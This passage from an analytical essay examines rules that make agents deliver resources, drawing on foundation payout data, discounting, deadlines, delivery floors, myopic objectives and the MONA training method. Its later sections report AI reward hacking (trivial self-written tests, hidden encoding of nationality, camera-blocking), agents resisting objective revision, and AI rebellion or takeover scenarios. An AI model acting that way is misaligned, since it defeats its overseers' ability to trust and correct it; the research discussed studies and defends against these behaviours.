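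These surveys do not show what foundations would pay out without the rule. Galle has better evidence because he compared the same foundations before and after their last living donor died. The timing of a death is largely random, so a sudden change afterwards probably results from the loss of the donor's influence. Galle combined tax records from 1987 to 2012 with a directory that listed each foundation's donors and whether they were alive. After the last donor died, the ratio of overhead to grants rose by about 12% and payout rates fell by about 7%. Within a few years, payout had dropped to the 5% minimum, where it stayed.

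Payout fell to the legal minimum, which suggests that some managers would have paid out less if they could. Lower payout alone might only mean that managers are more patient than donors. Galle's explanation is that managers run the foundation for their own comfort and security once nobody is watching. The rise in overhead fits this explanation better, although a foundation may also need more paid staff after losing an unpaid founder. Galle's payout figures are approximate, and for later years he had to estimate which foundations still had a living donor.

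*Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) finds that the 5% minimum payout, together with low interest rates, also led foundations to take more risk in search of higher returns. A foundation that invests cautiously while paying out 5% a year will shrink in real terms.

Critics want foundations to pay out at least 10% or 12% a year. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Higher Foundation Payout Rules Would Mean for Charities* replies that after thirty years under a 12% rule, a foundation's annual grants would be only about a fifth of what they would be under the 5% rule. A simple calculation with a 7% return gives about a quarter. But under the same assumptions, the 12% rule delivers more each year for the first 12 years, and its cumulative total stays higher for the first 26. Judging the rules by grants after thirty years would also justify lowering the minimum, because a foundation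 that paid out 2% a year would by then be making slightly larger grants than one that paid out 5%.

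## Discounting, risk of loss and deadlines as ways to force delivery

The 5% rule makes foundations pay out money every year, whatever their managers prefer. A designer can also try to make an agent deliver by making it discount later benefits or by giving it a deadline. Even without either, the risk of losing everything might stop an agent from waiting. The fund with a single payment is a good test of this, because nothing else in that example limits the delay.

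### Growth against discounting and risk

Suppose that the value of the delivery grows at a rate g, the agent discounts at the rate ρ, and the hazard rate is α. If growth is continuous, delivering at date T has a present value proportional to

e^((g − ρ − α)T).

If ρ + α is greater than g, this value falls as T increases, and the agent delivers at once. If ρ + α is less than g, the value rises without limit, so there is no best date and the agent waits forever. If the two are equal, every date is equally good.

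Here g is the rate at which the delivery's value to the principal grows. It is lower than the fund's growth rate if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For example, with a return of 5% and a curvature of 0.5, g is 2.5%.

A constant discount rate therefore can't make this agent deliver in year 20. If g is 5%, the agent waits forever at a combined rate of 4.9% and delivers today at 5.1%. An agent that can deliver every year responds more gradually, delivering a larger share as the discount rate rises.

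The risk of loss is a weak substitute for discounting if it is lower than the growth rate. The values in the table are multiples of the starting value, calculated with 5% growth, a 2% hazard rate and no discounting.

| Year of delivery | Value if nothing goes wrong | Chance of delivering anything | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 82% | 1.35 |
| 50 | 12 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 148 | 13.5% | 20 |
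| 200 | 22,000 | 1.8% | 403 |
| 500 | 72 billion | 0.005% | 3.3 million |

Delivering in year 200 has about twenty times the expected value of delivering in year 100, although the agent would fail more than 98% of the time. The average is high only because the fund becomes enormous in the few cases where it survives. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore keeps waiting, and it has an even chance of losing everything by year 35. If it never stops waiting, it is certain to lose everything eventually.

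Uncertainty about the risk can make waiting look even better. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* explains that if an agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving for t years is 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k is 10%, twice the growth rate. If the agent knew the hazard rate was 10%, it would deliver at once. But if it is uncertain, the expected value of delivery falls to 82% of the starting value in year 10, returns to about the starting value by year 25, reaches about 13 times that value in year 100 and keeps rising without limit. This happens because the hazard rate might be very low, and over a long enough period the growth in those cases outweighs the losses in the others.

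### When growth slows down

If growth gradually slows, the best delivery date can be in the future without being postponed forever. The agent should wait while the value grows faster than ρ + α and deliver when the growth rate falls to ρ + α. For example, the best date for the fund whose delivery is worth F/(F + 100) was year 28 at a discount rate of 1%, and it is year 8 at a combined rate of 2%. At 2.5% or more, the agent should deliver immediately.

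If the value grows by the same amount each year, then after T years one more year adds 1/T of the current value. Without discounting, the agent should deliver when this growth rate equals the hazard rate α, which happens at T = 1/α. If α is 2%, that is year 50.

*An optimal stopping paradox*, an online post, argues that an agent in this situation would wait forever. It describes a company whose value rises by a constant amount at each step, with a constant chance of shutting down. The owner must decide when to sell. According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so if waiting is right at the start, it is always right.

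But the owner's problem changes, because the owner has more to lose as the company becomes more valuable. Suppose the company's value rises by 1 a year and the risk of losing it all is 2% a year. In year 10, waiting another year adds 1 and has an expected loss of 0.2, which is 2% of 10. In year 50 the expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain, and in year 60 it is 1.2. The post's premise is correct for exponential growth, where the gain from waiting grows in proportion to the amount at risk.

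The post considers six replies and finds none satisfactory. One is to choose the best selling date at the start and keep to it. The post argues that this would be irrational once the date arrives. But in year 50, an owner who looks only at the future also wants to sell, so no commitment is necessary. The post also argues that an owner with a finite lifetime would wait until the very end, which is true only if the lifetime is shorter than 1/α.

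Even so, the best plan often fails. At a hazard rate of 2%, the best date to sell is year 50, and the company has a 37% chance of surviving until then. Lowering the hazard rate doesn't improve the plan's chance of success, because the best date moves later. At 1%, it moves to year 100 and the chance is still 37%, though the sale then brings in twice as much.

If value instead grows with the cube of time, another case from the post, the best date is three times as late and the chance of success is only 5%. The table shows how a 3% discount rate would change the best plan.

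| Value grows in proportion to | Best year, no discounting | Chance of delivering | Best year, ρ = 3% | Chance of delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 50 | 37% | 20 | 67% |
| t² | 100 | 13.5% | 40 | 45% |
| t³ | 150 | 5% | 60 | 30% |

An agent can therefore calculate correctly, have a best plan and follow it, and still be likely to deliver nothing. Discounting helps because it brings delivery forward to a date when the fund is more likely to still exist.

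### Growth that is too fast to build on

*Irreversible investment under predictable growth* (Lange and Teulings, 2021) describes a case in which sufficiently good prospects prevent investment. An investor owns a vacant plot of land and can build on it once. The investor chooses when to build and how large to make the building, but can't change the building afterwards. Rents are growing unusually fast, and their growth gradually returns to normal.

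In the paper's main example, capital costs 6% a year, rents grow by 1% a year in the long run, and about 15% of any extra growth fades each year. In the simplest version of the model, a building of the best size costs 70% of its value. The investor should build only if the first year's rent covers the cost of capital. For a building worth 100, that cost is 6% of 70, or 4.2 a year.

When rents grow at their normal rate, a building worth 100 earns 5 a year in rent, so the investor should build. Faster growth raises the building's value straight away, but the higher rents come later, so current rent becomes a smaller share of the value. If rents grow about 3.45 percentage points faster than normal, a building worth 100 earns only 4.2. If they grow any faster, the investor should wait, however high current rents are. Higher rents would justify a larger building, but its cost would rise in proportion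 to its value.

The investor eventually builds because the extra growth fades. If it starts at 10 percentage points, it falls below 3.45 after about seven years. Long-run rent growth also has to be low enough. Since a later building can be larger, the profit from building grows more than three times as fast as rents, or about 3.3% a year in the example. If rents grew by more than 1.8% a year in the long run, this profit would grow faster than the 6% cost of capital and there would be no best date to build.

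Lange and Teulings find that investors have little to gain by waiting under high growth if the size of the building is fixed. Random changes in growth make investors wait at lower growth rates than they otherwise would. Lange and Teulings suggest that the model may explain why land in booming cities stays vacant, which other economists have blamed on regulation, and they propose an empirical test. The result applies only to one-time, irreversible investments that can be made larger by waiting, such as a single payment from a growing fund.

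### Whose risk counts

The hazard rate combines risks to the resources, the agent and the principal, and an agent may count the wrong ones. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year with a 2% yearly risk of loss, and the principal is an elderly person with a 4% yearly chance of dying. If only this person's benefit matters, the combined hazard rate of 6% exceeds the growth rate, so the agent should deliver at once. An agent that considers only the risk to the fund will wait forever. If the principal is a town, it survives the death of any one resident, so the designer has to decide whether the agent serves the present residents or whoever lives there later.

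An agent can also overestimate the risk by treating its own replacement as a loss. If the fund would pass safely to a new manager, the principal loses nothing when the agent is replaced. But an agent that counts only what it delivers itself would include the chance of replacement in its hazard rate, and might deliver too early.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related difference between an agent and its principal. In the paper's model, an agent has a budget that rises with its rewards and falls with its losses, and it has to stop if the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore can't lose more than its remaining budget, while the principal may have to bear the rest of the loss.

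Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1, or give a moderate or extreme answer. The moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 20. The extreme answer has a 95% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 100.

| Action | Average reward for the principal | Average reward for an agent with a budget of 10 |
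|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the agent chooses the extreme answer because it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of only 10. If many rounds remain and its budget is low, it asks for more detail to stay in the conversation. With a large enough budget, it generally gives the moderate answer, which is best for the principal.

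A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the extreme answer risked losing 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would still count a loss of only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer has to make an alternative more attractive, and that this is sure to work only if some action can't lead to the bad outcome. In the example, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9. Their results are mainly theoretical and assume a perfectly rational agent with a single resource and known probabilities.

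In the model, a poorly funded agent concentrates on surviving when plenty of time is left. Shortly before the end it gambles, and someone else bears the losses. This suggests that the threat of ruin is a poor way to make an agent deliver, although the model isn't about postponing delivery.

An agent may also be able to reduce the risks it faces. If the fund grows by 5% and the hazard rate is 6%, the agent delivers at once. If it can lower the hazard rate to 4% by spending a little on better protection, it will prefer to do that and wait forever. Better protection does not change a pure discount rate, because that rate is part of the agent's objective.

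### Fixed deadlines

A fixed deadline makes the agent with the growing fund deliver, but only on the last permitted day, so the principal's chance of receiving anything depends on the date. With growth of 5% and a hazard rate of 2%, that chance is 82% if the deadline is in year 10 but only 13.5% if it is in year 100.

The agent also has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn 1. After jumping, it loses 1 at every step until the time limit. The best plan is to stay until the last step, then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping.

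Deadlines can also encourage risky behaviour. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit. At each step, it has a 50% chance of moving forward one place if it stays in the queue. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but adds a 10% chance of a crash that ends the attempt. With four places to go and four steps left, the car has a 6% chance of arriving if it stays in the queue and a 41% chance if it overtakes every time.

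People with deadlines also tend to act late. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) reports that in bargaining experiments most agreements came in the final seconds, and that in some settings at least a third of negotiations may fail.

*Clauses with Claws* (Leal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a financial deadline with large sums at stake. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, raises money from investors and then usually has 18 to 24 months to merge with a private company. If it completes a merger in time, the sponsors who set it up typically keep 20% of its shares. Otherwise, it has to return the money to its shareholders, and the sponsors get nothing.

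A sponsor with a year left can turn down a mediocre company and hope for a better one, but with a month left, the alternative is probably no merger at all. Leal and colleagues examined 1,231 SPACs that went public between 2009 and 2024 and found that the chance of merging rose faster and faster as the deadline approached. Share-price returns when a merger was announced were 4–8% lower for late mergers than for others.

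Some contracts seem to prevent this. Late mergers did worst without clauses that tied sponsors' rewards to the merged company's performance or limited side benefits for investors. The best combinations of clauses removed the whole penalty for merging late, and all of them committed the sponsor to buying shares when the merger closed. The clauses made no measurable difference to earlier mergers. But sponsors weren't assigned their contracts at random, so those who accepted strict terms may also have been better at finding companies.

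SPAC shareholders also get their money back if the sponsor does nothing. A similar rule for an agent with a growing fund could pay the money to the principal automatically on the deadline, even if the agent is late, has forgotten or still thinks waiting is better.

### Renewable deadlines

A deadline does not guarantee delivery if the agent can extend it. The agent will postpone the date by a year for the same reason it first wanted to wait, and will do so again a year later. Requiring the principal's permission may not help either, because a principal who asks only whether the benefit would be larger next year will agree every time.

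Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later, show how much the terms of an extension matter. *Extending Fund Lifespans* (2024), by Goodwin, a law firm that keeps a database of fund terms, puts the usual life of these closed-end funds at 8 to 12 years. Almost all of them permit extensions, typically two of one year each. If nobody can change the limit, a ten-year term with at most two one-year extensions is in effect a fixed term of twelve years.

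Abuzov, Gornall and colleagues say the standard ten-year term has become "more aspirational than realized". Managers have found other ways to keep assets for longer. One is the continuation fund, a new fund that buys a company from an older fund run by the same manager. S&P Global's *Muted exits push private equity continuation funds to 8-year high* (2026) reports continuation funds raised $62.67 billion in 2025, the most since at least 2017. An investors' association called these deals "inherently conflicted" because the manager is on both sides of the sale.

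Delay isn't the only reason for continuation funds. Weak markets had made it hard to sell companies, and some managers held good assets that they expected to improve. A consultant quoted by S&P Global said others were putting off admitting losses. Continuation funds also let existing investors take cash instead of staying, and Abuzov and colleagues find that they typically do. An extension is much less dangerous for a principal who can leave with their share than for one who must wait for the agent.

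### The ethical objection to discounting

Ramsey's objection to giving later enjoyments less weight matters in practice, because an agent may need a high discount rate to deliver at all. If there is no risk of loss, the rate must be above 5% a year for the agent to pay out from a fund that grows by 5% a year. At a continuous rate of 5%, a benefit to someone a hundred years from now counts less than a hundredth as much as the same benefit today.

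A high discount rate can also impoverish later people. Despite his objection to discounting, Ramsey studied it in the same article and found that if the discount rate is higher than the interest rate, a community uses up its capital and consumption falls towards the "barest subsistence level". The fund that pays out every year shrinks in a similar way if the return is 5%, the curvature is 2 and the discount rate is 8%. The agent then delivers 6.5% of the fund each year, and after a century the yearly delivery is less than a quarter of its initial level.

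One reply is that a designer can care equally about every generation and still choose a discount rate for an agent's objective because of how it makes the agent behave. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* notes that researchers already treat the discount rate as a setting to adjust, and describes discounting as a way to make programs perform well under risks that were absent from their training.

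This reply is convincing when the agent would otherwise never deliver, because later generations lose nothing if the agent pays out today instead of keeping the money forever. It is less convincing when the agent would have delivered anyway, as an optimal saver with a curvature of 2 does every year without any discounting. Adding a discount rate would then shift benefits from later people to those alive now, which is what Ramsey objected to.

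Discounting for a real risk avoids the objection, since a benefit in a hundred years counts for less only because it is less likely. But a designer can't raise the real risk to whatever level would make the agent deliver. Programming the agent to believe in a higher risk would be worse than openly adding a discount rate, because the agent might also act on the false belief in other ways, such as spending too much on protection.

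A discount rate introduced to make an agent deliver sooner also makes distant harm count for less, if the agent applies it to everything. At 5%, the agent would accept up to 148 units of harm in a hundred years for one unit of benefit today, and about 22,000 units if the harm came after two hundred years. For example, it might store dangerous waste cheaply if the containers were likely to last a century.

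The designer could discount benefits but not harms. The agent would then need to distinguish clearly between harming people and failing to help them. If it counted a future flood as a harm that a larger fund could prevent, it would again have a reason to keep investing, because that harm would not be discounted.

Even without discounting, a fixed delivery date can lead to the same neglect if the agent ignores everything after that date. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible within a time limit. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall if the run had continued. When they had the program estimate the value of what would follow the cut-off, it learned to hop for at least a million time steps, although each training run lasted only 200. A designer can likewise require an agent to deliver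 by a certain date while making it count the harm its actions cause afterwards.

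## Satiable goals, delivery floors and short-sighted objectives

Discount rates and deadlines change how an agent treats time. A designer can instead change what the agent values or what it may do, for example by giving it a goal it can finish or by requiring it to deliver something every year.

### Goals with an upper limit

A satiable goal is one that an agent can achieve completely, so that further resources add nothing. Suppose the agent with the growing fund wants the principal to receive 1,000 in total and places no value on anything beyond that. The fund reaches 1,000 in year 48. After that the agent neither gains nor loses by waiting, because delivery in year 480 achieves the goal just as fully as delivery in year 48. The cap therefore gives the agent no reason to deliver at any particular time.

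Bostrom argued that an agent with a satiable goal might not stop gathering resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the argument with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are ten. Another check makes success slightly more probable and stopping gains it nothing, so it keeps checking and turns more and more resources into equipment for checking.

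An agent that seeks certainty before it delivers is worse for its principal than the paperclip agent, which has at least made its paperclips. Suppose a fund of 1,000 grows by 5% a year and has to pay for a flood barrier. Nobody knows exactly what the barrier will cost, and a half-built one is useless. The chance that the money runs out is 10% if work starts with 1,000, 5% with 2,000 and 1% with 10,000. The agent wants only one finished barrier. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of failure by about a twentieth of its current value, so the agent never starts.

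This argument holds only if delay carries no penalty. The table shows what happens if the agent subtracts a small amount for every year the town goes without a barrier.

| Yearly cost of delay, as a share of the barrier's value | Year in which work starts | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 127 | 0.02% |
| None | Never | – |

Any fixed penalty for delay above zero eventually makes the agent deliver, because the agent can't gain more by waiting than the remaining chance of failure, which keeps shrinking. The same penalty would not have this effect on an agent with an uncapped goal. Its fund gains 5 in the first year and 50 a year once it holds 1,000, so waiting becomes more attractive over time. A cap and a penalty for delay therefore work only in combination. Each tenfold cut in the penalty postpones delivery by almost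 fifty years.

A designer could also tell the agent to settle for a good enough chance of success, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If 95% is good enough, the fund is large enough in year 15. But an agent told only to reach 95% can satisfy that instruction by starting in year 15 or any later year, so the designer has to tell it to start as soon as the chance reaches 95%.

One reader of the guide suggested limiting how much energy an agent may use. That limit might stop a paperclip agent from covering the world in factories. But leaving money in a fund takes hardly any energy, so the agent with the fund could wait forever without exceeding it.

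### A limit for each year

A cap works differently if it applies to each year separately. Suppose the principal can use up to 10 a year, and anything above that is worthless. Later payments then can't make up for a year without delivery. If the fund starts at 100 and earns 5%, an agent that doesn't discount invests everything for about 15 years, until the fund reaches 200, and then delivers 10 a year forever, which is the simplest form of Ramsey's bliss.

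When delivery starts depends on where the designer sets the cap. With a cap of 100 a year, the fund must first grow to 2,000, which takes about 61 years. The agent waits this long because it values every unit below the cap equally. With a utility curvature of 2, it starts delivering in the first year.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AIs to value additional resources less as they gain more. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to make it affordable to make deals with an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, so that it has something to lose by rebelling.

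Forethought recommends aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Suppose α is 0.01. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5, because utility never exceeds 1. Cooperating for a payment of x is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 at about $394. At a discount rate of 10%, that comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted them to pay.

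As proposed, this training would probably not make an AI deliver sooner, because the utility function covers the AI's own wealth, not what its principal receives. Forethought also wants the AI to remain useful to employers who don't share its caution, and suggests paying it in a way that makes it risk-neutral with their money, much as hedge funds do with their traders. An AI trustee on such a contract could have the usual reason to let the fund grow. Forethought adds that an AI that gets less utility from each extra dollar need not be less motivated, so a rich AI might work as hard for the next dollar as a poor one.

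Forethought discusses the worry that AIs might save their pay and gradually take control. It replies that risk-averse AIs would be extremely reluctant to buy risky assets, which would make it almost impossible for them to grow rich. This reply is weaker for safe assets, because an AI that doesn't discount the future prefers a certain 105 next year to 100 today, however risk-averse it is.

The same function would have more effect if the designer applied it to what the principal receives. With the fund of 100, a single payment, 5% growth and a 2% yearly risk of losing everything, a risk-neutral agent waits forever. If the agent instead values a delivery of F at 1 − e^(−0.01F), the best date is year 9, when the fund has an 83% chance of still existing. After that, the extra growth is no longer worth the risk. Without any risk or discounting, however, the agent still waits forever, as it did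 when it valued a delivery at F/(F + 100).

Applying the function to each year's delivery separately would also affect timing. Under Ramsey's rule, which assumes no discounting and no risk, the agent should then save 1/α a year. If α is 0.5, an agent with a fund of 100 saves 2 of its income of 5 and delivers 3 in the first year, and deliveries rise by 0.1 a year. If α is 0.01, it aims to save 100 a year, which exceeds its income for about 61 years, so it delivers nothing until then. A designer who wants early delivery therefore needs to give the agent a strong aversion to small deliveries in any single year.

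It is uncertain how precisely anyone could instil such a function. Forethought reports that in initial experiments, risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. A loose approximation may be enough for deals with AIs, but getting the timing of delivery right requires more precision, as the difference between delivering at once and waiting 61 years shows.

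### How a delivery floor works

A delivery floor requires the agent to hand over a minimum amount or share in every period, regardless of how the agent values time. The table shows a fund that starts at 100, earns 5% a year and pays out exactly the floor at the end of each year. The floor is a share of what the fund held at the start of that year.

| Floor | Yearly change in the fund | Delivery in year 1 | Delivery in year 50 | Total over 20 years | Total over 50 years |
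|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +2% | 3 | 7.9 | 73 | 254 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 250 |
| 7% | −2% | 7 | 2.6 | 116 | 223 |

The 7% floor delivers the most over 20 years and the least over 50. No floor is best for everyone, so the designer has to decide how to weigh the people alive now against those who come later.

A floor can give an agent a best plan when it would otherwise have none. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, curvature is zero and the floor is 3%. If the agent delivers one extra unit today, next year's delivery falls by 0.03 units, and the loss grows by 2% a year after that. After 26 years the losses total more than one unit, and they keep growing. Delivering exactly the floor every year therefore eventually gives a higher total than any other permitted plan. Without the floor, the agent would keep cutting its deliveries towards zero. Shiell's ban on falling consumption did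 not prevent this, because it allowed any share, however small.

The same reasoning explains why an agent is likely to deliver no more than a floor requires. With a 3% floor, an agent that would have delivered less delivers exactly 3%, much as many foundations stay close to their legal minimum. The floor has no effect on an agent that would have delivered more anyway.

Delivery floors also help when an agent keeps moving its horizon or wrongly trusts its successors to deliver. An agent that always plans to deliver next year still has to deliver this year's minimum, and it can't leave that to its successor. A floor works only if someone can enforce it, or if the agent treats it as binding even when breaking it would benefit the principal more.

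A delivery floor can be a fixed amount or a fixed share of the fund. If the agent has to deliver 3 a year, the fund grows to about 519 in 50 years, and the floor is then less than 0.6% of it. If it has to deliver 7 a year, the money runs out in the 26th year. A fixed share adjusts to the size of the fund, but it lets deliveries fall after a bad year, when the principal may need them most.

### Meeting the floor with useless deliveries

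A delivery floor has to define what counts as a delivery, and an agent that would rather keep investing will try to meet that definition with as few resources as possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a closely related problem in which a principal values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can't raise every attribute at once.

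They prove that if the agent's optimization settles at a state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The principal values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement. The principal's total rises from 16 to 20, the highest possible, when all four attributes reach 5, so an early check would find the system working well. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other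 two are zero, which leaves a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing value and rising costs both tend to produce the second condition.

An agent under a delivery floor tries to keep the fund large, so it has a reason to cut any costly feature that the rule doesn't measure. Suppose the rule requires it to deliver goods each year with a listed value of 5% of the fund. If the agent buys unsaleable goods at a tenth of their listed price, it spends 0.5% of the fund a year, and the fund grows ninefold in 50 years, while its accounts show full compliance. Useless goods leave the principal about as badly off as having no floor, and harmful goods, such as spoiled food, could leave the principal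 worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the agent hold constant every attribute its objective leaves out, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to do when there are many such attributes and some are unknown. The other is for the principal to revise the objective regularly, so that it always counts the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. In the example, the principal would count the first two attributes until all four were equal and then stop the system.

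Revising the objective works only if the agent does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the principal makes revisions, and allows those revisions. The agent may resist them, because keeping its goals unchanged is one of the convergent instrumental goals that Bostrom describes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

A simpler remedy for many floors is to have the agent pay in money. The principal then decides what to buy, so the rule doesn't have to describe usefulness. The agent can still cheat, for example by lending the money and counting the loan as a delivery, but such tricks are easier to list in advance. Paying in money doesn't help when the principal needs something money can't readily buy, or can't manage money at all.

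Recent work with language models has run into the same problem. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for short answers and learned to explore too little on tasks that required several tools in sequence. The training also didn't reward the timing of actions the agent took ahead of time, and this timing drifted from one round to the next. The paper's general lesson is that "whatever the signal omits, optimization trades away". If a delivery floor counts how much an agent pays each year but not when, the timing of payments may drift too, for example towards paying everything on 31 December.

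More careful wording is only part of a solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that strong enough optimization can turn small flaws in an objective into systematic exploitation. It recommends both improving the reward and limiting how far training can move a model, since neither is enough alone.

### Agents that count only the present step

An agent that cares only about the present step has no reason to delay delivery so that it can deliver more later. With the single-payment fund, it hands over 100 on the first day. This solves the timing problem but has a serious drawback. If the fund could pay out every year, the agent would still hand over everything at once and leave nothing for later years.

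*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online post, calls such agents time-limited myopic and examines whether they would ignore the future. Its example is a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only points from the current episode should press the button, but the post lists several reasons why it might not.

- The agent may expect its earlier selves to reason as it does. If it refrains from pressing, they probably refrained too, which spared it a loss of 10. Refraining then seems 9 points better than pressing. Arntzenius and colleagues rejected this kind of reasoning for Eve's advisers, but an AI might accept it.
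- The agent may not know which step it is at. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step should not press.
- The agent may suspect that an earlier self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. It might then give up points to benefit that earlier self.

An agent can care only about the present and still have the wrong goal. The post's extreme example is an agent whose goal is to avoid pressing the button. The equivalent for a fund is an agent that cares each day only about making that day's closing balance as high as possible, and so never delivers anything. Short-sightedness therefore helps only if the agent values delivery itself.

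The post also distinguishes how an agent is trained from how it thinks. A designer can reward each step separately, but the resulting agent may still think beyond the present step. And if the reward is a person's approval, the agent has an immediate incentive to influence that person. One response is to shield the person from the action's persuasive effects, but they still need some information about the action to judge it.

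### Foresight from an overseer

A purely short-sighted agent would turn down every investment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that leaves the long-term planning to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at a late step also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. Under MONA, training strengthens each action only according to

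immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer has to give it without seeing how the action turns out.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings.

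In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

The second setting involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as possible without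 knowing the nationality.

The third was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box for more reward. The agent also loses 0.01 points at every step, which gives it a small incentive to finish. Agents that planned only one step ahead, with good approval, pushed in one box, while those that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

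In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the released data from a version with a neural network. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA led to none. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with that of a trained model. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. This weak performance may be mostly due to too little training, since Heath's pilot runs used at most about 3,000 training steps and the original used around a million.

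The method works only if approval is a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the model again made hidden use of nationality. None of these experiments included a reward that grows with waiting, so they provide no direct evidence about agents that postpone delivery.

### Whether a short-sighted agent can invest

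In principle, a short-sighted agent can still make worthwhile investments if its overseer takes later benefits into account. Suppose an agent can give a village 20 today or spend the 20 on a pump that provides 10 a year for five years. If the agent counts only today's benefits, it gives the village the money. If the overseer recognises the pump's later benefits and gives buying it an approval score of 50, the agent buys the pump. Farquhar and colleagues prove that myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) produces a best plan if approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible plan.

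The growing fund has no best plan, so this ideal approval doesn't exist for it. A natural substitute is to base approval on the overseer's own plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent whose approval comes from the value of an expert's plan does at least as well as the expert. But their proof is for tasks that end, and the result can fail for a fund that grows forever.

Suppose the overseer would deliver in year 20, or at the first opportunity after that. Delivery in year 20 is worth 265. If the agent waits, the overseer's plan would deliver 279 in year 21, so waiting gets an approval of 279 and the agent waits. In year 21 it compares 279 with 293 and waits again. It never delivers, although it looks only one step ahead and the overseer intended to deliver in year 20, because the approval is again based on the mistaken assumption that someone will deliver next year.

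The overseer can avoid this by judging the decision to wait instead of calculating what the next year would bring. If year 20 is the right time to deliver to the town, the overseer should give no approval for waiting in year 20. The agent then delivers, and it has no incentive to prepare a way around that judgement in earlier years, because its objective doesn't include what happens in later steps. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by giving an overly favourable forecast of next year's growth. A principal who finds such forecasts convincing would face the same endless delay as before.

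Giving the agent a slightly longer horizon is not a safe compromise. It often improves performance, but it also makes multi-step hacking more likely, and if the fund is growing, the agent again always plans to deliver at the end of its horizon. A longer horizon can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead.

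The main drawback of MONA is that the agent misses good investments that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct. For an agent that manages a town's fund, the loss may be modest, since an overseer can judge the case for a pump or a flood barrier without exceptional foresight.
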